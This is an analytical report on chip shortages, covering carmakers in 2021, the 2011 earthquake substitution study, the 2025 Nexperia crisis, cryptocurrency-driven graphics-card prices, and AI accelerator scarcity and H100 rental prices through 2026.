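Some companies redesigned their products around the chips they could get. In 2021 Tesla switched to alternative microcontrollers and rewrote its firmware, the software built into a device, to run on them. Elon Musk told investors that this took weeks. Few rivals could work that fast, because their suppliers wrote much of the software. Hackaday (2021) describes engineers at smaller companies using specialized chips as ordinary processors, and gives the hypothetical example of a product with a Bluetooth chip whose radio is never used.

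Other carmakers saved chips by leaving features out. General Motors built some vehicles without heated seats, or without the system that switches off the engine when the car stops. This kept production going, although buyers got a worse car. There were also reports that a German carmaker was taking chips out of new washing machines, much as Backblaze had taken hard drives out of their cases.

Carmakers used many of the scarce chips in their most profitable models. They also offered fewer discounts, and S&P Global Mobility notes that some made higher profits from lower sales. So the shortage hit buyers of cheap cars hardest, even though their cars needed fewer chips. An accelerator shortage could similarly hit users of free or cheap AI services hardest, if companies dropped those services and used the reduced supply for their highest-paying customers.

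After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota told its suppliers to hold several months of chips. These stocks protected the company early in the shortage, but it too had to cut production in the summer of 2021. A stockpile can cover a stoppage of a few months, but not a two-year shortage.

By 2022, GM, Ford and Nissan were negotiating directly with chipmakers, paying more per chip and accepting larger inventories. Ford had partnered with the foundry GlobalFoundries, and GM had made arrangements with seven chip producers. These deals could get carmakers a larger share of existing output, but increasing total output still depended on new fabs.

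### How little manufacturers could substitute in 2011

Carmakers' workarounds are hard to quantify, but *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) carefully estimates how much substitution factories in the United States managed when the 2011 earthquake interrupted supplies from Japan.

The study linked confidential US census and customs records to data on company ownership in order to follow the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies month by month. Inputs from Japan made up nearly 22% of these firms' costs, compared with 1% for other firms. The study compared the subsidiaries with other multinationals, weighted to match them in size and industry. Monthly production figures were not available, so it used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in for its output.

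Imports of parts and materials by the Japanese-owned firms reached their lowest point in June 2011 and returned to trend in October. Output fell immediately and by about the same percentage as imports. The American factories apparently found almost no replacements.

The study summarizes this as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a firm can replace one input with another. This is not the elasticity of demand used in the price formula. If a firm's other inputs stay fixed, the study's basic production function gives

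output / normal output = [(1 − μ) + μ × m^((ψ − 1)/ψ)]^(ψ/(ψ − 1))

Here *μ* is the scarce input's normal share of costs, *m* is the fraction of its normal supply that still arrives, and *ψ* is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the supply of an input that makes up 22% of costs falls by half. Output falls by 14% if the elasticity is close to 1, and by 31% if it is 0.2. As the elasticity approaches zero, the drop in output approaches 50%, because every product needs a fixed amount of the missing part.

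A more detailed version of the model compares the six months before the earthquake with the six months after. For the Japanese-owned firms, it gives an elasticity of 0.2 between Japanese and other materials. The elasticity between materials and the firm's own labor and equipment was only 0.03, so extra workers could do almost nothing to make up for missing parts. For other firms that used Japanese materials, the elasticity between Japanese and other materials was higher, at 0.42 to 0.62.

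Boehm and colleagues warn that such numbers depend on how long a disruption lasts. The one they studied lasted about half a year, and most of the Japanese-owned firms' trade was within their own corporate groups, where parts may be harder to replace than those bought on the open market. Canadian and Mexican sales are also an imperfect measure of output. Still, for the first months after a cut in a specialized component, it is reasonable to start by assuming that output falls one-for-one with the component's supply. HBM is probably such a component for accelerators.

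### Weaker demand ended the shortage

Chipmakers responded to the shortage with record investment, but little of the new capacity opened in time to help. Before 2021, they had never spent more than $115 billion a year on equipment and buildings. An industry forecast cited by the Commerce Department put spending at nearly $150 billion in 2021 and more than that in 2022. In late 2022, Rolland told fDi Intelligence that this spending had only a limited effect on lead times, because much of the capacity would not open until 2023 or later. He attributed the drop in lead times mainly to weaker demand.

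Demand weakened first for phones and computers, the same products that had used up the spare capacity in 2020. By September 2022 Dell's supply chain was almost back to normal, and Dell was using up the components it had accumulated. Intel and Nvidia were selling less to PC makers, while the chipmakers Microchip and Infineon were still struggling to fill orders for other chips. Intel said in October that it would cut costs by as much as $10 billion by 2025. The research firm Omdia described "severe oversupply" in consumer electronics while chips for electric cars and industrial equipment were still in high demand.

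The glut reached other chips later. At the end of 2023, waits for eight of the 13 kinds of car chips tracked in TechInsights' *Automotive Semiconductor Lead Times* had fallen back below 16 weeks, but processors and controllers still took almost 22. In 2022 Texas Instruments, a large maker of analog chips, had sold most of its capacity for the year and was asking customers for forecasts covering 78 weeks. By early 2024 it was competing aggressively for customers, according to Jabil, a contract manufacturer that buys its chips.

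Contract prices fell as slowly as they had risen. The US producer price index hardly changed during 2023 and did not drop below its October 2021 level until August 2025. TSMC had announced another 6% increase for January 2023, when lead times were already falling. This price response was slow by the standards of the first section's table.

The shortage ended because people wanted fewer computers and phones, which is not very reassuring for AI compute. If Taiwan's fabs were lost, AI companies would probably still want more accelerators, and it would take a recession or a collapse in AI investment to end the shortage in the same way.

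### Had buyers learned by 2025?

In late September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, because it worried that Nexperia's technology would end up in China. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan, which had handled about 70% of the company's shipments. Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other basic parts that can cost a fraction of a cent. It had only about 5% of the market for such car parts by revenue but a much larger share by number of parts, according to S&P Global (2025).

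The disruption to Nexperia's supply should have been easier for carmakers to handle than the 2021 shortage. Ashar (2025), in *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?*, points out that other companies make similar parts, and that these are much easier to replace than microcontrollers. But a European car could contain up to 600 Nexperia parts of many kinds, so a carmaker would need several new suppliers. Ashar expected most parts suppliers' stocks to last only until the end of October.

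Some carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Reuters' *How Nexperia crisis disrupted auto supply chains all over again?* (2025) reports that Nissan and Honda cut production, and that several large German parts suppliers came within days of halting some of their production. In November, Honda made 53,646 cars in North America, 61% fewer than a year earlier. The company expected to lose 110,000 vehicles in the region because of the shortage, according to WardsAuto. Jiji Press' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025) puts the cost at ¥150 billion (about $1 billion), which works out to roughly $9,000 per lost vehicle.

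Larger stocks would have been cheap by comparison. Bosch, one of the biggest customers, bought about €200 million worth of Nexperia products a year, so an extra three months of stock would have tied up about €50 million. Yet Bosch did not have enough alternatives ready at first. A person at one European carmaker told Reuters that the company normally had no backup suppliers for these chips because the chips seemed cheap and easy to get. Nissan's chief performance officer, Guillaume Cartier, argued that three years was too short to change a whole supply chain. That is a fair defense for not having new suppliers, but it doesn't explain the lack of stock, since Toyota still had its policy of holding several months of chips.

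Buyers also panic-bought, as they had in 2021. Taiwanese chipmakers received many rush orders, and lead times for some car parts passed 12 weeks, according to TrendForce (2025). Z2Data, which sells supply-chain data, found that independent brokers' stocks of one kind of replacement transistor grew more than fifteenfold in October, while authorized distributors' stocks of Nexperia parts and their replacements fell sharply.

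Replacement was slow even for these simple parts. One Chinese carmaker told SemiMedia that testing replacements would take at least six weeks, but its stock would last only until mid-November. The German supplier Hella could need up to a year for testing and approval. Government decisions relieved the shortage sooner. China began to allow some exports in November, after the American and Chinese presidents met, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19.

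The company itself recovered more slowly. Its Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October, saying the Chinese unit refused to pay for them. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that the Chinese unit began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and reached trial production with Chinese partners in July and August 2026. Replacing the wafer supply for some of the industry's simplest chips therefore took more than half a year, even with willing partners and intact factories. Nexperia was still split in two that November, when it sued Wingtech for an estimated $2 billion in damages, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

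## What did the cryptocurrency booms do to graphics-card prices and supply?

Cryptocurrency miners helped push many graphics cards to two or three times their list price in 2017–2018 and again in 2020–2022. Miners bought cards only for the coins they would earn, so they stopped buying when coin prices fell, and Nvidia was left with too much stock both times. Both booms were demand shocks and differ in most ways from a factory loss, but they show what happens when some buyers of a scarce chip earn money from it and others do not.

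### How a coin's price set a card's price

Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network launched in 2015, paid people in its own coin, ether, for verifying transactions. Their computers competed to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The network issued roughly two ether every 13 seconds, according to the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), a collection of documents from an investors' lawsuit against Nvidia. Bitcoin miners had long since switched to custom chips, but Ethereum's puzzle needed fast memory close to the processor, which graphics cards have.

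Most miners joined pools, which shared out the coins according to each member's hash rate, the number of guesses a computer makes per second. A card's income was therefore

daily earnings = coins issued per day × coin price × (card's hash rate / network's hash rate)

If the price of ether doubled, each card earned twice as much, so miners had reason to buy more cards. Each new card then reduced the other cards' share of the mining rewards. Fortune (2018) pointed out that higher card prices also made mining less profitable. Miners' purchases therefore partly limited their demand for more cards.

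*GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) reports that Nvidia's RTX 3080 card earned an estimated $11.75 a day from mining, before electricity, on September 2, 2021. If the card drew 250 watts and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it cost $0.60 a day, which left $11.15 a day toward the card's price.

| Price paid for an RTX 3080 | Days to earn it back |
|---|---|
| $699 (list price) | 63 |
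| $1,661 (average resale price, June to September 2021) | 149 |

A miner could therefore pay more than twice the list price for a card and still hope to recover the money in five months. Gamers had no such income unless they also mined, as some did overnight.

The calculation assumes that ether keeps its price and that the network does not grow. Many miners who bought late were disappointed. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* mentions a man who spent $30,000 on equipment in mid-2021 and had earned only about $5,000 by the following year.

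Miners who already owned a card had reason to run it as long as the coins it earned were worth more than the electricity it used. At the prices above, ether could fall by 95% before the RTX 3080 stopped covering its running cost. A much smaller fall was enough to stop people from buying new cards.

### The boom of 2017 and 2018

Ether cost less than $10 at the start of 2017 and nearly $800 a year later, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), a ruling against Nvidia by the US securities regulator. Later that January it passed $1,400. TechSpot's *Why Building a Gaming PC Right Now Is a Bad Idea* (2018) lists typical asking prices at US online shops:

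| Card | List price | November 2017 | January 15, 2018 | January price / list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 570 | $170 | $250 | $540 | 3.2 |
| AMD RX 580 8GB | $230 | $310 | $660 | 2.9 |
| Nvidia GTX 1070 | $380 | $470 | $890 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia GTX 1060 6GB | $250 | $310 | $530 | 2.1 |
| Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti | $700 | $740 | $1,200 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia GTX 1050 Ti | $140 | $160 | $190 | 1.4 |

The pattern of price increases suggests that miners caused them. Miners mostly bought midrange and high-end cards, and the price of the cheap GTX 1050 Ti rose least. Prices of AMD's cards rose most, and AMD benefited most from sales to miners in 2017, according to Computer Graphics World's *JPR on Q4 2017 Add-In Board Market* (2018).

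Mining became less profitable around the middle of March 2018, and cards began to reappear in shops. PC Perspective (2018) reported that in May Nvidia was selling most of its range at list price again, with a limit of two per customer. Other sellers were slower to return to list price. TechSpot (2018) reported that a GTX 1060 6GB still typically cost $300 in July, 20% above its list price, though the best offer was $260. The extreme premium had lasted less than six months, and a milder premium had lasted more than a year.

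Sales of Nvidia's mining-only cards fell even faster, by 94%, from $289 million in February–April 2018 to $18 million in the next three months.

Estimates of how much miners bought differ widely. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks graphics hardware, estimated that miners bought more than three million cards worth $776 million in 2017, counting both makers. Three weeks earlier, *Crypto-Mining's Impact on PC Sales* (Peddie, 2018), by the firm's president, had put the number at 2.23 million. Consultants working for the investors who sued Nvidia estimated that miners spent $1.19 billion on Nvidia products alone between May 2017 and January 2018, which would be about 12% of the company's revenue for the fiscal year.

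The investors had an interest in a high estimate of Nvidia's mining revenue, but the bank RBC Capital Markets also produced a high one, $1.95 billion for the 18 months to July 2018. Nvidia had reported only $602 million of sales specifically for mining, so about two-thirds of the mining revenue probably came from ordinary gaming cards.

### The boom of 2020 to 2022

The second premium lasted much longer. Nvidia's new RTX 30 cards sold out as soon as they launched in late 2020, and prices didn't approach list levels again until mid-2022. Between June and September 2021, four of these cards sold for average prices of 1.5 to 2.6 times list on StockX, a resale site for unused goods that Wilson studied. An RTX 3080 with a list price of $699 sold for up to $2,400, according to The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage*.

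Makers shipped 11.8 million graphics cards in the first quarter of 2021, 24.4% more than a year earlier, according to *Graphic Add-In Board shipments Lift-off in Q1'2021* (Dow, 2021). Sales rose by 7.1% from the previous quarter, although they normally fall by about 5% in the first quarter.

In *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, Peddie estimates that miners and speculators bought about 25% of cards that quarter, or roughly 700,000 midrange and high-end cards. The percentage must refer only to midrange and high-end desktop cards, because 700,000 is just 6% of all cards shipped. Peddie compares card sales with PC sales and attributes any above-trend rise in cards sold per PC to miners, who seldom buy a whole PC. But gamers who upgrade old computers also raise the ratio, and the method misses miners who buy complete PCs.

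The consultancy Bitpro estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics processors from late 2020 to early 2022. Tom's Hardware calculates that this would buy 14.2 million cards at the average price of $1,056. That is about 19% of the desktop cards shipped in those six quarters, or 10% of desktop cards and laptop chips combined. It averages 2.4 million cards a quarter, more than three times Peddie's figure for early 2021. Miners plausibly bought 10–20% of graphics processors over the whole boom, but they must have bought a higher share of the best mining cards.

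Miners, pandemic demand for computers and the general chip shortage all contributed to high graphics-card prices. Some of the other components on a card cost up to 70% more than at the start of 2021. Dow blames both shortages and cryptocurrency for the prices.

Comparing graphics cards with ordinary computer processors helps separate the effect of mining from other causes. Processors faced the same pandemic demand, but miners had little use for them. TechSpot (2021) reported that the processor market was basically back to normal by July 2021, with AMD's popular Ryzen 5600X selling at or below its list price. Graphics cards were still expensive, so mining probably accounted for much of their remaining premium. However, cards also need more memory and power components than processors do, and those components were scarce. Nobody seems to have measured how much each cause contributed.

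### How closely did card prices follow ether?

The Economist found that second-hand graphics-card prices rose and fell almost in step with the price of ether, but by much less. Wilson's theoretical model assumes that miners bid up a card until its price equals the value of the coins they expect to mine with it, so a 1% rise in ether should raise the card's price by 1%. In practice, the card's price rose by about 0.2%.

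Wilson compared daily changes in ether's price with those of four Nvidia cards on StockX over 90 days in the summer of 2021. A 1% rise in ether was associated with a rise of 0.22% for the RTX 3080 and 0.19% for the RTX 3060 Ti, the two cards that offered the most hash rate per dollar. Wilson found no significant link for the RTX 3070 and RTX 3090, and concluded that people who weren't miners set their prices. With so few days of data, the difference between the cards could be due to chance. Changes in ether's price explained only about 8% of the daily variation in the RTX 3080's price.

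When Wilson extended the period to December 2021, the RTX 3080's response fell to 0.15% and the RTX 3060 Ti's was no longer significant. Ethereum's developers planned to end mining in the first half of 2022, so miners could expect fewer months of income from a high coin price than before.

Comparing daily changes may miss a slower response. *Analyzing the correlation between the cryptocurrency market and the computational market* (Torres-González, 2025) used a year of Amazon prices, up to April 2022, for an AMD card, the RX 6700 XT. It tested whether the card's price and ether's price tended to return to a stable relationship after drifting apart, which economists call cointegration, and then estimated how quickly they did so.

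| Country | Long-run rise in card price per 1% rise in ether | Share of the gap closed each day |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.31% | 8% |
| Germany | 0.33% | 14% |
| Japan | 0.60% | 11% |

At these speeds, half of any gap would close in five to nine days. But the evidence for a long-run link is weaker than the study suggests. The US result passes the threshold for testing a single price series but not the stricter one that economists normally use for cointegration. In Germany and Japan, the study's own tests suggest that card prices lacked the random drift that the method assumes.

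Still, an effect of about 0.3% would explain why the fall in ether in 2021 lowered card prices so little for gamers. If ether halved, a card's price would fall by only 19%, so a card that cost twice its list price would still cost 1.6 times as much as list. TechSpot described a similarly slow decline in card prices that July, when ether had lost more than half its peak value.

### Mining limits, rationing and resale

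Nvidia tried to split the market by selling miners a separate product. It launched its first mining-only processors in May 2017 and tried again in 2021 with cards that had no video output. But miners had reason to prefer gaming cards, which they could resell to gamers when mining became unprofitable. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2018 that miners who couldn't get the mining-only cards had bought gaming cards from shops instead.

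Mining-only cards also don't add supply if they use chips that could have gone into gaming cards. Torres-González suggests making them from defective chips that can calculate but not display video, which would avoid this problem.

In 2021 Nvidia also built a mining limiter, called Lite Hash Rate, into many of its gaming cards. In principle, this should lower the price miners would pay. If the limiter had halved the RTX 3080's earnings, a miner who wanted to recover the purchase price in 149 days could have paid only about $790. But Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the limit, and miners kept copies after the company withdrew it. Programs such as NiceHash and NBMiner later got around the limit too. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Ethereum* concludes that the limiter did not improve the situation, and that only the crash in coin prices and the end of mining did. AMD set no limits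 because it considered miners customers too.

Retailers tried to ration cards. In the first boom, some refused to sell to people they knew were miners. In 2021, the electronics chain Best Buy made customers come to a store and sold them one card each. Online, scalpers used bots to find and immediately buy cards in stock. Some scalpers mined with the cards while waiting to resell them on eBay, where prices were about twice retail.

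Shops and resellers therefore got most of the extra money. Peddie reached that conclusion in both booms, though Nvidia and AMD did earn higher margins in the first. When an RTX 3080 that Nvidia sold for $699 was resold for $1,661, the extra $962 did not fund more production.

### The gluts of 2018 and 2022

Nvidia had expected mining to contribute to sales throughout 2018. In August it cut that forecast to zero, but Huang assured investors that the company understood its sales channel and that the excess stock would clear. By November, about 12 weeks' supply of Nvidia's midrange cards remained unsold. The company took a $57 million charge for unsold components and stopped supplying its best-selling card, the GTX 1060, to the channel for a quarter. Its share price fell 28.5% in two trading days, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion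 to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026).

Huang said prices fell more slowly than expected because sellers had tried to protect them. Customers waited for prices to stop falling, and even then sales took time to recover. Nvidia also couldn't see how much stock its rival's partners held. A fall in demand can therefore leave cards unsold for months before prices drop enough to sell them.

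In May 2022 the SEC fined Nvidia $5.5 million for failing to tell investors how much mining had contributed to its gaming sales. The case concerned two quarters of 2017, when gaming revenue was 52% and 25% higher than a year before. Nvidia settled without admitting or denying the findings. A separate lawsuit by investors continues, and in March 2026 the court allowed it to proceed as a class action.

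By the time of the fine, the second boom was ending. Fortune (2022) reported in June that miners might be selling off their cards and that shipments of graphics processors had fallen 19% in a year. The head of Corsair, which makes computer parts, had predicted that cards would fall below list price by the end of that month. In August, Nvidia announced about $1.3 billion of charges, mainly for excess inventory, some of which was not gaming products. Peddie had expected the mining-only cards and the limiter to protect the company from another crash like the one in 2018.

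Ethereum ended mining on September 14, 2022, when it switched to a way of verifying transactions that does not need graphics cards. Until then, roughly 20 million graphics processors had been mining, according to Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022). That equals about five months of desktop card sales at the 2021 rate. Some owners moved to other coins, but many sold their cards, which competed with new ones.

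### Why makers were slow to expand

Nvidia could not track which gaming cards went to miners. Its sales staff in China thought mining was driving much of the sales growth, but the company had to estimate the amount from assumptions. Some gamers also mined at night, which made mining demand even harder to separate from gaming demand.

Specialists also had trouble forecasting demand. In December 2017, *Crypto-currency impact on Add-in Boards* (Dow, 2017) forecast that mining demand would taper off that quarter and become very small during 2018. The forecast was right about 2018 as a whole, but card prices roughly doubled first. According to a press release posted on TechPowerUp, Peddie said before the second boom peaked that anyone buying a high-end card for mining would be "very foolish", because Ethereum would soon make such cards obsolete. However, early buyers probably made good profits.

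This uncertainty discourages investment. Suppose a new production line costs $1 billion and earns $400 million a year while demand is high. If demand lasts five years, the maker gains $1 billion. If it lasts one year, the maker loses $600 million. Ignoring interest, the line is worth building only if the chance of five years of demand is above 37.5%.

If the line takes two years to build and a passing boom would be over by then, the possible loss grows to the full $1 billion and the required chance rises to 50%. A new fab takes two to four years, so neither mining premium lasted long enough for a fab ordered at its start to help much.

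The risk is greater for a product that buyers can resell, because after a boom makers lose the extra customers and also have to compete with the used hardware those customers sell.

### What carries over to a loss of chip supply

The mining booms can't show how quickly supply recovers after a disaster, because graphics cards became scarce while factories were making more of them. A fall in coin prices also wouldn't end a shortage caused by the loss of chip factories. Manufacturers would have less reason to doubt future demand after such a loss than they did during the mining booms, because AI companies already wanted more chips before it.

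The way buyers compete does carry over to AI compute. Miners weighed a card's price against the income it would bring, while gamers weighed it against enjoyment, so when cards were scarce, miners could keep buying at prices that many gamers refused to pay. AI companies that sell computing time or paid services resemble miners, while a university lab that earns nothing from its accelerators is closer to a gamer.

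Scarcity can even increase what such buyers will pay. Ethereum issued about the same number of coins regardless of how many cards were mining. If half the network's hash rate had disappeared while the price of ether stayed the same, each remaining card would have earned twice as much. Miners could then have paid twice as much for a card and earned the money back in the same time. This implies an elasticity of demand of 1, the same as for an AI company with a fixed chip budget.

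The elasticity could differ for AI companies because they don't share a fixed pool of income. But if a shortage let them charge more per hour of computing, they too could justify paying more per chip.

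## What happened when AI accelerators themselves ran short?

Demand for AI accelerators, above all Nvidia's H100, surged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and buyers in 2023 waited months for delivery. TSMC then expanded its advanced packaging capacity nearly fivefold in two years, and the hourly rent for an H100 fell by more than three-quarters from its peak. Rents rose again in 2026, when processor wafers and memory ran short and makers could not add capacity for them as quickly as TSMC had for packaging.

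### Packaging ran short first

Nvidia had only just begun selling the H100 when demand rose sharply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,100 of them in the third quarter of 2022. Analysts later reported waits of "tens of weeks", according to an Epoch AI essay on lead times. Making an accelerator takes about 16 weeks, so a much longer wait was mostly time in a queue. But large orders could be slow anyway. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to one cluster.

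Advanced packaging was the step that held up production in 2023, according to CNAS. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but Epoch AI collected outside estimates for CoWoS:

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month | Growth over the year (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |

HBM sales also grew quickly. Micron put the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, although higher prices may account for some of the growth. By 2024, TSMC was making one to two million H100s a year.

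Packaging could grow this fast partly because it started so small. TSMC added about 23,000 wafers a month of packaging capacity in 2024. The world made roughly 280,000 advanced processor wafers a month in 2025, so adding the same number there would have raised output by only 8%. Packaging is also technically easier, because its wiring is far coarser than a processor's transistors. A packaging line therefore does not need the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that a processor fab needs. A fab's lithography equipment takes 12–18 months to arrive, and a major fab upgrade takes about two years, including installation and tuning.

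Outbidding phone makers for wafers became harder during 2025. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines ran at about 70% of capacity early in the year and later exceeded 100% at times, partly because the company delayed maintenance. By early 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis described packaging as "tight but easing", while wafers and memory had become the tighter limits. Even so, analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because packaging was short.

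### The rent for an H100

Many AI companies rent accelerators by the hour, so rental prices show how scarcity changed from month to month. In 2023 an H100 could cost about $8 an hour. By October 2024 some marketplaces were offering it for about $2, according to Eugene Cheah's *$2 H100s*. Cheah runs Featherless AI, which rents chips to run AI models for customers.

The later figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

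| Date | H100 rent per hour | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $8 | Peak short-term rate |
| October 2024 | about $2 | Offers on resale marketplaces |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions with specialized cloud providers |
| Late November 2026 | $2.95 | Price implied by market data |

The direction of the price changes is more reliable than the exact amounts, because the measures differ. In one week of October 2026, transactions averaged $2.74 while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The $8 peak also overstates what regular customers paid. SemiAnalysis found companies renewing H100 contracts in early 2026 at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, so those rates must have been far below $8 originally.

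Rental prices for AI chips fell after 2023 mainly because so many new chips arrived. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since then, according to Epoch AI. Small cloud providers led the price cuts, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle kept their rates largely unchanged, TrendForce reported in 2025, citing the Financial Times.

### Why an old chip became more expensive to rent

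The rent for a given chip normally falls, because each new generation does the same work more cheaply. If computation per dollar improves by 32% a year, an old chip's rent has to fall by 24% a year to stay competitive. But H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in the year to November 2026, according to Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), which made them about twice what they would have been after the usual decline.

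H100 rents rose, although before late 2025 most people in the market had expected them to fall as Nvidia delivered its next generation of chips, Blackwell. SemiAnalysis gives several reasons for the rise. AI agents and image and video generators used much more computing. Memory prices had multiplied, and server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, so some cloud providers postponed new clusters. AI labs also renewed the leases on their old H100s, which kept those chips off the market. Buyers who could not get new chips then competed for the remaining old ones.

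A rising rent on an old chip is good evidence of scarcity because the chip itself has not improved. An H100 did no more arithmetic per second in 2026 than in 2022. However, better AI models can make each hour of computing more valuable, which would raise rents even if there were enough chips to meet the old demand. SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents can go much higher before users drop out. That is an optimistic way to estimate demand, and the firm has an interest in the market because it sells rental data and helps arrange deals.

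Some analysts quoted by Sing Tao Daily thought the rise might partly reflect tighter credit. This is plausible, because a company that can't borrow cheaply to buy new servers may rent old ones instead.

The market for the newest chips weakened in the last weeks of November 2026. Rents on multi-year leases for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30–40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. SpaceX cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12, though Elon Musk said large clusters for training were still getting more expensive. Cheah had just signed leases of three to five years at 20% below October's average.

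The short-term price trend was less clear. One index for the B200, a Blackwell chip, fell by 8.8% between November 8 and 24, while another rose by 4.7% in the week to November 28. The H100's price also rose that week.

财联社 attributes the drop in rents to expensive financing, delays in building data centers, and a new US export order that left chips meant for other countries in the American market. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say some startups had rented more than they could use, which resembles the double ordering of 2021. The drop shows that demand for accelerators can weaken much faster than a fab can be built, though a few weeks of falling rents don't show that the shortage is over.

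### Nvidia's prices and the queue

Nvidia's selling prices seem to have moved much less than rents, although the company negotiates them privately. Epoch AI gives a release price of $34,000 for the H100 in 2022, while its sales estimates use about $25,000 for that year. Nvidia has raised prices mainly by launching new products. The H100 cost far more than Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2016, which sold for $5,700, but it did 17 times as much computation per dollar. When the bank Mizuho examined how price cuts would affect Nvidia's profits, it considered cuts of 4–13%, far smaller than the recent drop in some rents.

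When a chip's price holds steady, its existing owners gain or lose most of any change in rent. At $8 an hour, a $25,000 H100 in constant use earned back its price in 130 days. At $1.70 it took 20 months, and at $2.95 it takes just under a year. The true payback is longer because these figures leave out the server, the building, electricity and idle time. Server makers also took part of the gain, and SemiAnalysis recalls that they widened their margins sharply in the 2023–2024 shortage.

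As in the general chip shortage, suppliers also rationed by means other than price. Cloud providers usually set a fixed hourly rental price and change it only occasionally, so in a shortage their machines fill up before the price rises. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or similar chips in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

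Providers with chips to spare could pick their clients and demand longer contracts or larger prepayments. AI labs agreed to pay more than 20% of some long contracts in advance. Companies did not always get a discount for a long commitment. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that some were paying more than the current hourly rate to secure future supply.

TSMC rations its capacity in a similar way. According to CNAS, it reportedly refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips. TSMC also reserves capacity for customers with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less. After a disaster, a new AI company might therefore be behind long-standing customers no matter what it offered to pay.

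### Rival accelerators from the same fabs

Buyers found alternatives to Nvidia. By the end of 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers, and for a little over 66% of the total computing power of those chips. Google was second with its TPUs. Epoch AI describes the shares of Amazon, AMD and Huawei as smaller but growing. Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators but, according to Epoch AI, make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

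Google's output grew especially fast in 2026. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The total computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of two million H100s, because the newer TPUs were also more powerful. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips reached $16.7 billion in its third quarter, up 221% from a year earlier. The company expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

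Google had long used TPUs mainly in its own data centers, but in 2026 it began selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. OpenAI's first accelerator, also made with Broadcom, began shipping, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

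This substitution reduced buyers' dependence on Nvidia but hardly any of their dependence on TSMC. The processes come from Epoch AI:

| Designer | Accelerator | Manufacturing process |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper (including the H100) and Blackwell | TSMC, 4-nanometer class |
| Google | TPU v6 | TSMC, 5 nanometers |
| Google | TPU v7 | TSMC, 3 nanometers |
| Amazon | Trainium2 | TSMC, 5 nanometers |
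| AMD | MI350 | TSMC, 3 nanometers |

Nearly all rival designs need CoWoS and HBM, as Nvidia's chips do. Nvidia's newest chips, Vera Rubin, and Google's TPU v7 both use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, so a customer who switches to the TPU still competes for wafers from the same lines. Huawei is the main exception, with a separate manufacturing chain and about 6% of the AI chips made in 2025. Rival designs would help if Nvidia had a technical failure or raised its prices, but not if TSMC's fabs stopped.

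### Did chips limit the AI buildout in 2026?

In 2024 and 2025, the most common obstacle to building more AI capacity was electricity for data centers, not chips. CNAS argues that chip production became the tighter limit in 2026 and would probably remain so for at least another year. In November 2025, C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said that demand for the company's advanced processes was about three times its capacity. In January 2026, he said customers had told him to ignore power and other obstacles and "solve the silicon bottleneck first".

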